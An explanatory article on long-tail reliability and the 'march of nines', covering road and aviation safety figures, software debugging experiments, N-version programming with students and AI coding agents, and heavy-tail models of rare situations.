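# Long-tail reliability and the march of nines in safety-critical tasks

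## What a nine of reliability is, and why some tasks need many

Reliability is the chance that a system does its job when someone depends on it. Engineers often count it in nines. A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three, and each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. Two nines is plenty for an AI system that recommends films but can be useless for one that drives a car with nobody at the wheel. The remaining nines have tended to come slowly, and people who build driverless cars call this slow climb the "march of nines". Much of the difficulty comes from what statisticians call a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many situations, each rare (a sofa on the motorway, a police officer waving traffic through a red light), together carry a large share of the risk.

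### Failures, exposure and the choice of unit

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use over which they were counted, such as miles driven, hours flown, or scans read. Ten wrong readings in 1,000 scans is a failure rate of 1 in 100 per scan, or two nines. A failure probability of p per use corresponds to −log₁₀(p) nines, so fractions are possible, and 99.5 percent success is about 2.3 nines.

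| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 |
| 99.99999% | 7 | 0.1 |
| 99.999999% | 8 | 0.01 |
| 99.9999999% | 9 | 0.001 |

Percentages make these rows look closer together than they are. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the success rate by less than one percentage point, but it eliminates nine out of every ten failures.

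The number of nines also depends on the unit of exposure, sometimes heavily. A system that gets through 99 percent of miles without a failure has two nines per mile. If failures are independent, it completes a ten-mile trip without a failure about 90 percent of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), which is about one nine. It completes a hundred-mile trip without a failure only about 37 percent of the time, which is less than a quarter of a nine.

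Real road deaths show the same effect on a larger scale. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. The table below converts that rate into four units. The trip length, lifetime mileage and number of decisions are round numbers assumed for the arithmetic.

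| Unit | Assumed size | Deaths per unit | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driving decision | 100 per mile | 1.1 in 10 billion | 10.0 |
| One mile | | 1.1 in 100 million | 8.0 |
| One trip | 10 miles | 1.1 in 10 million | 7.0 |
| One driving lifetime | 600,000 miles | about 1 in 150 | 2.2 |

The deaths include passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, so the last row gives the average number of deaths per lifetime of driving, not a driver's own chance of being killed. The same drivers in the same year have ten nines or two, depending on the unit. If failure means a death, a machine with 99 percent success per driving lifetime would be about one and a half times as deadly as the average American driver, while one with 99 percent success per mile would kill someone every hundred miles on average.

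A tenfold cut in deaths per mile is also a tenfold cut in deaths per trip, at least while failures are rare. So people who disagree about how many nines a system has, because some measure per mile and others per trip, can still agree on how many it gained last year.

The right unit for measuring a system's reliability depends on when the danger arises. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives several examples. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its natural measure is failures per demand. Flight-control electronics are most likely to cause a safety problem at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight suits them better than a rate per hour. The losses from an airline booking system's failure depend on how long it stays down, so the share of time it is available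 is a better measure.

The number of nines depends just as much on what counts as a failure. *The March of Nines*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, uses rough figures for human drivers of one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. By those figures, human drivers have six nines of reliability per mile if failure means an injury crash, and eight if it means a fatal one.

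### When a failure costs more than a success is worth

A simple calculation shows why some tasks need many more nines than others. Suppose each success brings a benefit b, each failure does harm c, and a failure happens with probability p. The average gain per use is (1 − p)b − pc, which is positive only when p is less than b/(b + c). When c is much larger than b, this limit is close to b/c. By this break-even rule, a failure that does a thousand times as much harm as a success does good must happen less than about once in a thousand uses.

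In the first example, which uses invented prices, failures are cheap. A program drafts routine emails. A good draft saves a clerk $2 of time, and a bad one costs $4 to spot and rewrite. The program pays for itself as long as it fails less than 2/6, or one third, of the time. It gains $1.40 per email at 90 percent success, $1.94 at 99 percent, and just over $1.99 at 99.9 percent. The third nine adds only about five cents per email, too little to justify years of work.

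For a driverless ten-mile ride, the assumed benefit is $10 beyond the running costs, and the assumed cost of a death is $10 million. The limit b/c is then one death in a million rides, which is six nines per ride or seven per mile. A car that killed someone on one ride in a hundred would cause an average loss of about $100,000 per ride for a benefit of $10, and it would need four more nines to break even.

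Most driving mistakes kill nobody. If one serious mistake in a hundred ends in a death, the acceptable rate of serious mistakes is a hundred times the acceptable rate of deaths, so the requirement on mistakes is two nines looser. A human checker can loosen it further by catching failures before they do harm. This works well for emails, which can wait to be checked, but less well for a car at 70 miles per hour, because the person has little time to step in.

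The rule puts a price on a life, which many people reject. It also averages benefits and harms over everyone, although the passenger gets the ride and a pedestrian may be the one who dies. And it ignores how well people already do the task. At ten miles a trip, American drivers are involved in about 1.1 deaths per ten million trips, roughly a ninth of the break-even rate in the example. A driverless service could therefore pass the test and still kill about nine times as many people as the drivers it replaced. Where people already do a dangerous job tolerably well, the reliability threshold (the failure rate a system must reach before anyone lets it work without a person in charge) is likely to be near or below the human baseline, which is how often people fail at the same task in the same conditions.

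### How reliable people already are

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published on November 10, 2026, gives the newest official figure for American roads. It estimates 16,750 deaths from January through June, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 1.05 in the same months of 2025. The full-year 2025 rate of 1.10 is probably a better baseline because it covers all seasons, and the second half of that year must have had a higher rate than the first. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026. The difference between the two 2026 estimates is trivial when measured in nines, at about 0.04 of a nine.

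The baseline barely moves from year to year on this scale. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transportation research group TRIP, gives deaths per 100 million miles as 1.15 in 2015, 1.11 in 2019, 1.34 in 2020, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. The fall since 2021 is important for public health, but it amounts to a tenth of a nine, and the improvement over the decade from 2015 to 2025 was two hundredths of a nine.

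Differences between kinds of travel are much larger. In 2024, according to TRIP, motorcyclists died at a rate of 28 per 100 million miles and occupants of passenger cars at 0.78, a factor of 36, or about one and a half nines. Much of that gap exists because riders have no steel shell around them, so it reflects skill less than it seems to. Still, it is a reason not to compare a machine on one kind of road with a national average. The average also includes reckless and impaired drivers, whom nobody would choose as a standard, and NHTSA lists both kinds of driving among the leading causes of road deaths.

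The basic argument still holds. Measured by deaths per mile, every group in these figures has between six and a half and a little over eight nines. A system with two nines on the same measure would be about 900,000 times as deadly as the average. If two nines referred to injury crashes instead, the system would have 10,000 times as many as Kelly's figure of one per million miles. Progress from 90 to 99 percent is entirely below the human range, even though it looks nearly complete on a percentage scale, and this changes how long AI seems to take to match people.

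A 99 percent score on an AI test is rarely comparable to a reliability figure drawn from road statistics. Test designers tend to pick hard items and count every error, whereas road statistics cover billions of uneventful miles and count only the worst outcomes. An AI that gets one hard test question in a hundred wrong would not necessarily crash every hundred miles, but its test score cannot show whether it is anywhere near as reliable as a human driver.

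Not every life-and-death task needs eight nines. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, which was only a proposal when they wrote. They note that human surgeons were known to fail quite often, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. It might also operate in cases where a human surgeon could not. A high-stakes task needs very high reliability mainly when the people already doing it are good at it, or when society insists on something better than human performance.

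### The one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft

In civil aviation, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of airliners, sets a limit of fewer than one occurrence per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour, for each catastrophic failure condition. A catastrophic failure condition is a distinct way in which the aircraft's systems could fail and cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The target is usually summarized as fewer than one catastrophic failure of any kind per billion flight hours, but the official limit applies to each condition separately.

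Milder failures get looser limits. A minor failure, which might cause passengers some discomfort, may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, which involves physical distress and possibly injuries. For a hazardous failure, which might seriously hurt or kill a small number of people, it is about once in 10 million. Each step up in severity requires two more nines. The break-even rule would produce the same pattern if each class of failure were a hundred times as bad as the one below, although the regulators did not derive their numbers that way.

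The nine nines required of aircraft systems date from Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That allowed one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking that the total stayed under this limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred such failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which limited each condition to one failure per billion flight hours.

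The famous figure of one failure per billion flight hours rests on two round guesses, but it is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it implies a probability of about 0.1 that one such failure will occur at all in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft flies around 3,300 hours a year, the fleet accumulates about 100 million hours, and a billionth of that is 0.1. They find the requirement reasonable because the system in question is one of many on board. Their point is stronger if all hundred assumed failure conditions are exactly at the limit, because the expected number of catastrophes in the same fleet would then be ten, or a hundred if the requirement were one nine looser.

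The FAA does not rely on the number alone. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. The version of the requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote excludes software faults, and they doubt that anyone could demonstrate such a low failure rate for complex software with the methods available when they wrote.

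### Where the "march of nines" comes from

Counting reliability in nines is much older than driverless cars. In *availability and resiliency*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Meyer (2000) explained nines as ordinary jargon for the share of time a computer or website is running. Three nines allowed just under 8.76 hours of outage a year, and five allowed about five minutes. He called four nines extremely difficult for a single machine and five almost impossible for an affordable one, but said several machines together could do better.

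The word "march" is harder to date. Kelly writes in The Technium that the phrase has been common in high technology for many years, and gives the purity of silicon wafers and the uptime of web hosts as examples. Rev's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020) records Elon Musk using it on a call with investors in July 2020. He said he was very confident that the functions of full self-driving would be complete by the end of the year, and that "a long March of Nines" would follow, with a "massive amount of work" for each order of magnitude of reliability. He left open how much better than a human driver the car would have to be.

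Many people now associate the phrase with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He popularized it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly any human job). Musk had used it in public five years earlier, while Karpathy was working for him. Who coined it remains unclear. Kelly's essay discusses Karpathy's remarks, so it must be later and can't be the origin.

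Karpathy said that "every single nine is a constant amount of work." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the first. He recalled that in about 2014 an early car from Waymo, Google's driverless-car project, drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He limited the argument to work where failure can do great harm. He included serious software, because one mistake could leak the personal data of millions of people.

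His evidence is a recollection, with no measured failure rates behind it. He told Patel that in about five years at Tesla the team went through two or three nines, though he was unsure which, and that would be one nine every 20 to 30 months. He also did not say whether he meant nines per mile or per trip, but this matters less because a tenfold cut is the same in either unit, so the pace would barely change.

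Kelly reports in The Technium that some technologists expect each nine to take ten times the effort of the last, a harsher rule of thumb than Karpathy's, under which each nine takes the same effort. If the first nine takes one unit of work, six nines take six units under Karpathy's rule and 111,111 under the other. Kelly calls the equal-effort version workplace folklore, and neither he nor Karpathy offers failure counts that could show which rule fits better. Software engineers have kept such counts by logging how long a program ran before each failure while they removed its faults one by one.

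## What software debugging records and redundancy experiments found

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. A fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is the wrong result that appears when some input triggers it. One fault may cause a failure on every second input, another on one input in a million. Littlewood and Strigini treat a program as starting with a finite number of faults, each with its own failure rate. Testers can only fix the faults they have seen, and faults with high rates tend to cause failures first. As debugging goes on, each new failure takes longer to appear, and fixing the fault behind it lowers the program's failure rate by less.

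### Longer waits for smaller gains

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test records from a command and control system. After every tenth failure, they used a statistical model to estimate how long the program would run, on average, before it failed again. The table shows four of their ten estimates, with both times in units of execution time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
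|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 90 | 29,361 | 617 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time rose nearly twelvefold, but mean time to failure rose only 3.6-fold, a gain of a little over half a nine.

Later fixes improved reliability by about the same proportion as earlier ones, but they took more testing. The forty fixes between the 40th and 80th failures multiplied the mean time to failure by 1.7 and took about 14,000 units of test time. The forty between the 90th and 130th also multiplied it by 1.7 but took 45,000 units. The data come from one program, and the estimates depend on the model, though Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their own work.

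The last faults in a system may almost never cause an error. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's data on some large software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No tester could wait for such an error, and fixing any one of these faults would barely change the failure rate. But a system with a thousand of them would fail about once every five years, and 5,000 copies running around the clock would fail about a thousand times a year in total.

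### How many fixes make a nine

An ordinary debugging record covers only one sequence of failures and fixes, so it is hard to tell whether a fault appeared early because it caused failures often or by chance. In *Software reliability*, a study for NASA, the Boeing researchers Nagel and Skrivan (1982) addressed this by repeating the debugging many times. Two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. The researchers fed each program random inputs and compared its answers with those of an older program that had done the same job for some time. When the new program failed, they recorded how many inputs it had taken and fixed the fault. After several fixes, they put all the original faults back and started again with fresh inputs, up to 50 times. They found that individual faults caused failures at widely different rates, and that the logarithm of the program's failure rate fell nearly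 linearly with the number of fixes.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, used the figures for one of these programs, A1. Each version in the table below has one fewer fault than the one before it. The last two columns are calculated from the failure probability.

| Version of A1 | Failure probability per input | Nines | Average inputs until next failure |
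|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9803 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1068 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.002602 | 2.6 | 384 |
| 4 | 0.002104 | 2.7 | 475 |
| 5 | 0.001176 | 2.9 | 850 |
| 6 | 0.0007659 | 3.1 | 1,306 |

Butler and Finelli's straight-line fit to these figures is ln p = 0.236 − 1.415v, where p is the failure probability per input and v is the version number. Each fix therefore multiplies the failure probability by e^(−1.415), or about 0.24. Each added nine requires a tenfold reduction in failure probability, which takes ln(10)/1.415, or about 1.6, fixes, whether it is the second nine or the tenth.

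If a program fails with probability p on each input, testers need an average of 1/p inputs to find the next fault. That is a thousand inputs at three nines and a million at six. Under the fitted line, each nine takes the same number of fixes, but finding the faults to fix takes ten times as much testing as it did for the previous nine.

Butler and Finelli extended the line to a failure rate of one per billion hours for a program that handles one input a minute. The program would need about 17 fixes, only 12 more than A1 had already received. But the 17th fault alone would take about 22 billion test inputs to appear, or 42 years of testing even at a thousand times the speed of real use. The same calculation gave between 19 and 66 years for the six programs in the original study.

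Computers have since become much faster. If tests ran a thousand times faster than real use, the 42 years would shrink to about two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that judges the answers is correct.

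The fitted line also helps to reconcile Karpathy's equal-effort rule with the rule of tenfold effort. Both could be true of the same project, because each nine takes about the same amount of work to diagnose and repair faults but requires ten times more exposure to find them. The calendar time for each nine then depends on how fast the exposure grows. A team that can run ten times as many tests for each new nine will keep a steady pace, but with a fixed number of test machines, each nine will take much longer than the last.

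### How far to trust the straight line

The line is a rough fit even for A1. The first two fixes gained 2.6 nines, and the next three gained only about half a nine. At that later pace, each nine would take five or six fixes. Butler and Finelli's slopes for the six programs also differ a lot, from about 0.6 to 4.2 fixes per nine.

The general pattern has held up better than any single slope. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, repeated the experiment with more programs and found the same pattern. They also corrected some errors in the published figures for A1, whose last version should have had a failure probability of 0.0006, but this makes little difference to the argument. They were surprised by how little the slope depended on the programmer or the language. On the same problem, a programmer with over 20 years of experience started with a failure probability of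 0.0013 per input, while a junior colleague had started at 0.98. The experienced programmer therefore started nearly three nines ahead, but the later gains per fix were fairly similar. Another NASA-sponsored study, *An experiment in software reliability*, reported an approximately straight line for radar-tracking software too.

All of this assumes that every fix works. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. Engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

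It also assumes that the program keeps receiving the same mix of inputs. When Nagel and colleagues reran one program with a different mix, one of its faults occurred about six times less often, although the program's overall failure rate at each stage changed less. A change in inputs can also make faults more common, so a system that reached a certain number of nines in one setting may have fewer in another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in a different one.

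The number of fixes per nine also stays constant only if fault rates are spread out so that each fix removes about the same share of the remaining risk. If the remaining risk came instead from a thousand equally rare faults, engineers would have to fix 900 of them to gain one nine. Adams's 5,000-year faults suggest that large systems may be closer to this case than the small programs in the NASA experiments were. If so, the repairs get harder and the wait for faults to appear gets longer with each nine.

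### Three versions and a vote

Because finding faults is so slow, engineers might instead accept imperfect parts and add backups. For example, three systems can do the same job and the majority answer wins. The vote goes wrong only when at least two of them fail together. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability of exactly two failures is 3p²(1 − p) and that of three is p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. Three systems with three nines each would together have about five and a half nines.

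The gain is even larger at higher reliability. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred at the same failure rates.

Engineers can often reasonably assume that hardware components will fail independently, because they can put them in separate boxes with separate power supplies, so that a part wearing out in one does not affect the others. Software does not wear out, but three copies of a program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes many copies or backups fail together. A driverless fleet faces the same danger when every car runs identical software.

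N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write different programs from the same specification. By the mid-1980s, it was in use in safety-critical equipment. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps (movable surfaces on the wings). If they disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the aircraft had to land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs for traffic control around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. These designs require less of their redundant programs than voting does, because a disagreement only has to trigger a safe response.

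Knight and Leveson gave both examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), then tested the assumption behind them. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and checked the answers against a program that had already passed several million tests.

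Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 had at least three nines of reliability per input. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

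Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, considered only one of the two ways this can happen. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so being taught in the same classroom does not explain them.

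Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. There was reason for caution about the result, since most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their courses, the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that the method was useless. However, Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main conclusion.

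### Why hard inputs defeat every version

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately will make mistakes on those parts. Programs can therefore fail on the same inputs even when no programmer copied another and no two programs contain the same mistake.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard. Each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, independently of the others, and no version fails on any other input. Each version then has a failure rate of one in 10,000, or four nines. The simple formula predicts that a majority vote among three versions will fail about three times in 100 million. But the vote fails on 2.8 percent of hard inputs, so its true failure rate is 28 in a million. Voting adds about half a nine, rather than the three and a half the formula predicts. If each version failed on half of the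 hard inputs, voting would gain nothing, and above one half it would increase the failure rate.

Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, which is higher for harder inputs. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate p. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ. If the versions failed independently, this chance would be only p². The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can be far larger than p² for a reliable system with a few very hard inputs. In the example, p² is one in 100 million, while the variance is about one in 100,000.

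The benefit of a backup therefore depends heavily on whether it tends to fail in the same situations as the main system. A second camera program trained on similar pictures may well fail in the same low sun. A radar, which does not depend on visible light, probably has different hard cases. This is a reason to prefer backups that work on different principles, although they still share some hazards with the main system, such as a wrong instruction given to both.

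### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Cheap AI-written software has revived interest in voting, since a new version of a program no longer requires a new team. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language on the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

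Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the faulty programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three programming languages.

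Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, a gain of about half a nine. Their count of expected coincidences implies that independent failures would have left only about 0.3 per million, a gain of about three nines. Even the half nine overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 per million, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program.

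The failure rates in this experiment also depend on the inputs. When Shape of Code retested some of the generated code with data points that tended to be closer together, the failure rate rose by as much as 3.9 times.

In a larger comparison, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Using groups of three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, or 43 percent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups drawn from a single model achieved 27 percent of that gain. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference, so asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for using several models.

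Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures were more strongly linked on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. That would be bad for safety, because edge cases are where a backup matters most. However, the score they use grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which could explain some, and perhaps all, of the increase.

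Shared errors also appear outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, the figure was 99.87 percent. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models answering a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. Part of that shortfall presumably comes from giving weak models an equal vote.

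*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some errors even when they were highly confident. But it used only 46 questions, and at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

It is unclear whether better models will make better backups for one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared which wrong answers models chose and found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests models' programs failed and found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. Both results could be right for their own kind of task.

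Anyone relying on a backup in a dangerous job would therefore have to measure how often it fails together with the main system. Butler and Finelli show how hard this can be. Suppose each of three versions fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, a vote among them would go wrong about three times in 10 billion hours. If two versions instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers would believe the system was more than 300 times as safe as it was.

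## Mathematical models of rare situations and how slowly they are learned

Unlike a program's faults, which are all inside the program, many of the dangers to a driverless car come from outside it, and nobody has a complete list of them. Mathematicians model this by sorting everything a system might encounter into kinds of situation and giving each kind a probability. They can then calculate the chance that the next situation will be of a kind the system has never encountered.

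The speed of learning depends mostly on how fast the probabilities fall from the most common kind of situation to the rarest. In a thin tail they fall quickly. For example, if each kind is half as common as the one before, the kinds after the twentieth together make up about one situation in a million. In a heavy tail, the probabilities fall slowly enough that rare kinds remain a large share of the total. If the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k^1.5, the kinds after the twentieth make up about 17 percent of all situations, and those after the millionth still make up about one in 1,300.

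The phrase can also refer to sizes instead of kinds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on AI training, gives the standard definition that a quantity has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. There could be a heavy tail of kinds of accident even if every accident did the same harm, so evidence for one tail is not evidence for the other.

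### Two worlds with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds that differ only in how many kinds of dangerous surprise they contain. In both, a car meets such a surprise once per million miles on average, and engineers test it for a billion miles and perfectly fix every problem they see.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
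|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise, all kinds together | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles per surprise of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average sightings of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds still unseen after the test | probably none | about 99,000 |
| Miles per surprise after all the fixes | probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The test produces about 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. With 100 kinds, the chance of missing any particular one is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, so the testers will very probably see them all. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are of different kinds. The engineers then make about 1,000 successful repairs, but these remove only 1 percent of the danger and improve reliability by 0.004 of a nine.

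Koopman calls this the "heavy tail testing ceiling". A few months earlier, in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he had warned that driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe if real-world surprises have a heavy tail. He did not claim to know that they do, and the slide that describes the real world this way has a question mark in its title.

In the example, reliability keeps improving, but very slowly. When all kinds of situation are equally rare, each additional nine takes the same number of miles, about 230 million with 100 kinds and 230 billion with 100,000. American drivers cover 230 billion miles in about 25 days, but that distance is far beyond any test fleet.

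Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, a post for the driving-technology company Mobileye, give a similar example with 1,000 equally rare problems. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, meets one of these problems about once a day. Cutting the failure rate tenfold means fixing 900 of them. Their estimate of around three years for this assumes that every day brings a new problem. As the fixes accumulate, the cars increasingly meet problems that have already been fixed, so the expected time is about 2,300 days, or more than six years.

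### How fast the unseen share falls

Some real hazards are much rarer than others, so a more realistic model gives the k-th most common kind a probability of C/k^a, where C is a constant and a is greater than 1 so that the probabilities can add up to one. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Suppose the system correctly handles every kind of situation it has encountered before and fails on every other kind.

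After n situations, the chance that the system has never met a kind with probability p is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The system has almost certainly met a given kind if p is well above 1/n, and almost certainly has not if p is well below it. If the k-th most common kind has probability C/k^a, with a > 1, the boundary lies where C/k^a = 1/n, so the system has met roughly the first n^(1/a) kinds, ignoring constants. The kinds after the k-th have a total probability proportional to k^(1−a). Substituting n^(1/a) for k gives an unseen share proportional to n^(−(1−1/a)).

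To gain a nine, the system must cut this share tenfold, which takes 10^(a/(a−1)) times as much data.

| a | Unseen share falls in proportion to | Data needed for one more nine | Data needed for three more nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | n^(−0.2) | 100,000 times | 10^15 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 2 | n^(−0.5) | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 3 | n^(−0.67) | about 32 times | about 32,000 times |
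| Very large | n^(−1) | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If a fleet's total experience doubled every year, each additional nine of reliability would take about 3.3 years in the bottom row, 6.6 years at a = 2, and 10 years at a = 1.5.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this result for a deliberately simple learner that memorises every example and cannot generalise to new ones. At a = 2, the formula gives an unseen share of about 0.9 percent after 10,000 examples and 0.09 percent after a million. Most of the remaining errors after n examples come from kinds with a probability near 1/n, which are expected to appear about once in that many examples.

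Hutter also shows that if the list of situations never ends, a memorising learner needs at least about ten times as much data for each additional nine. Even when the probabilities of the situations fall exponentially, the unseen share shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The programs in the NASA debugging experiments, where each fix cut the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, behave like this thin-tailed case. The learner can do much better only if the list is finite, because it will eventually have seen every situation.

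### Estimating the share nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate how much of the tail they have missed without knowing its shape. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a log of 1,000 unusual situations contains 300 kinds that appear only once, about 30 percent of future unusual situations will be of kinds not in the log.

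This works because an entry removed at random from the log would be new to the rest of it only if its kind appeared once, and the chance of picking such an entry is 300 in 1,000. In Koopman's example, the estimate after a billion miles would correctly be close to zero with 100 kinds and about 99 percent with 100,000. The estimate varies with which rare kinds happen to turn up, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses the size of this error.

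Deciding which situations count as the same kind is harder. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) adapted the method to machine learning and tried it on data from wrist and body sensors. In one public dataset, 1,533 short recordings covered 14 activities, such as walking. Adding the angle of the sensor split these into 44 categories, and adding the intensity of movement split them into 78. Each split left more of the data in categories with few examples. An even finer division left about 95 percent of the data in categories with fewer than five examples.

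They found a similar 95 percent for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and argue that the problem is general. But 275 admissions spread over very many possible codes will look sparse whatever the tail is like. They calculated their results from the observed frequencies without the Good-Turing correction, so the 95 percent doesn't account for situations missing from the data. The estimate also depends on how situations are classified. For a driverless car, a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat at dusk could count as a new kind of situation or as just another pedestrian.

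### Why one sighting may not be enough

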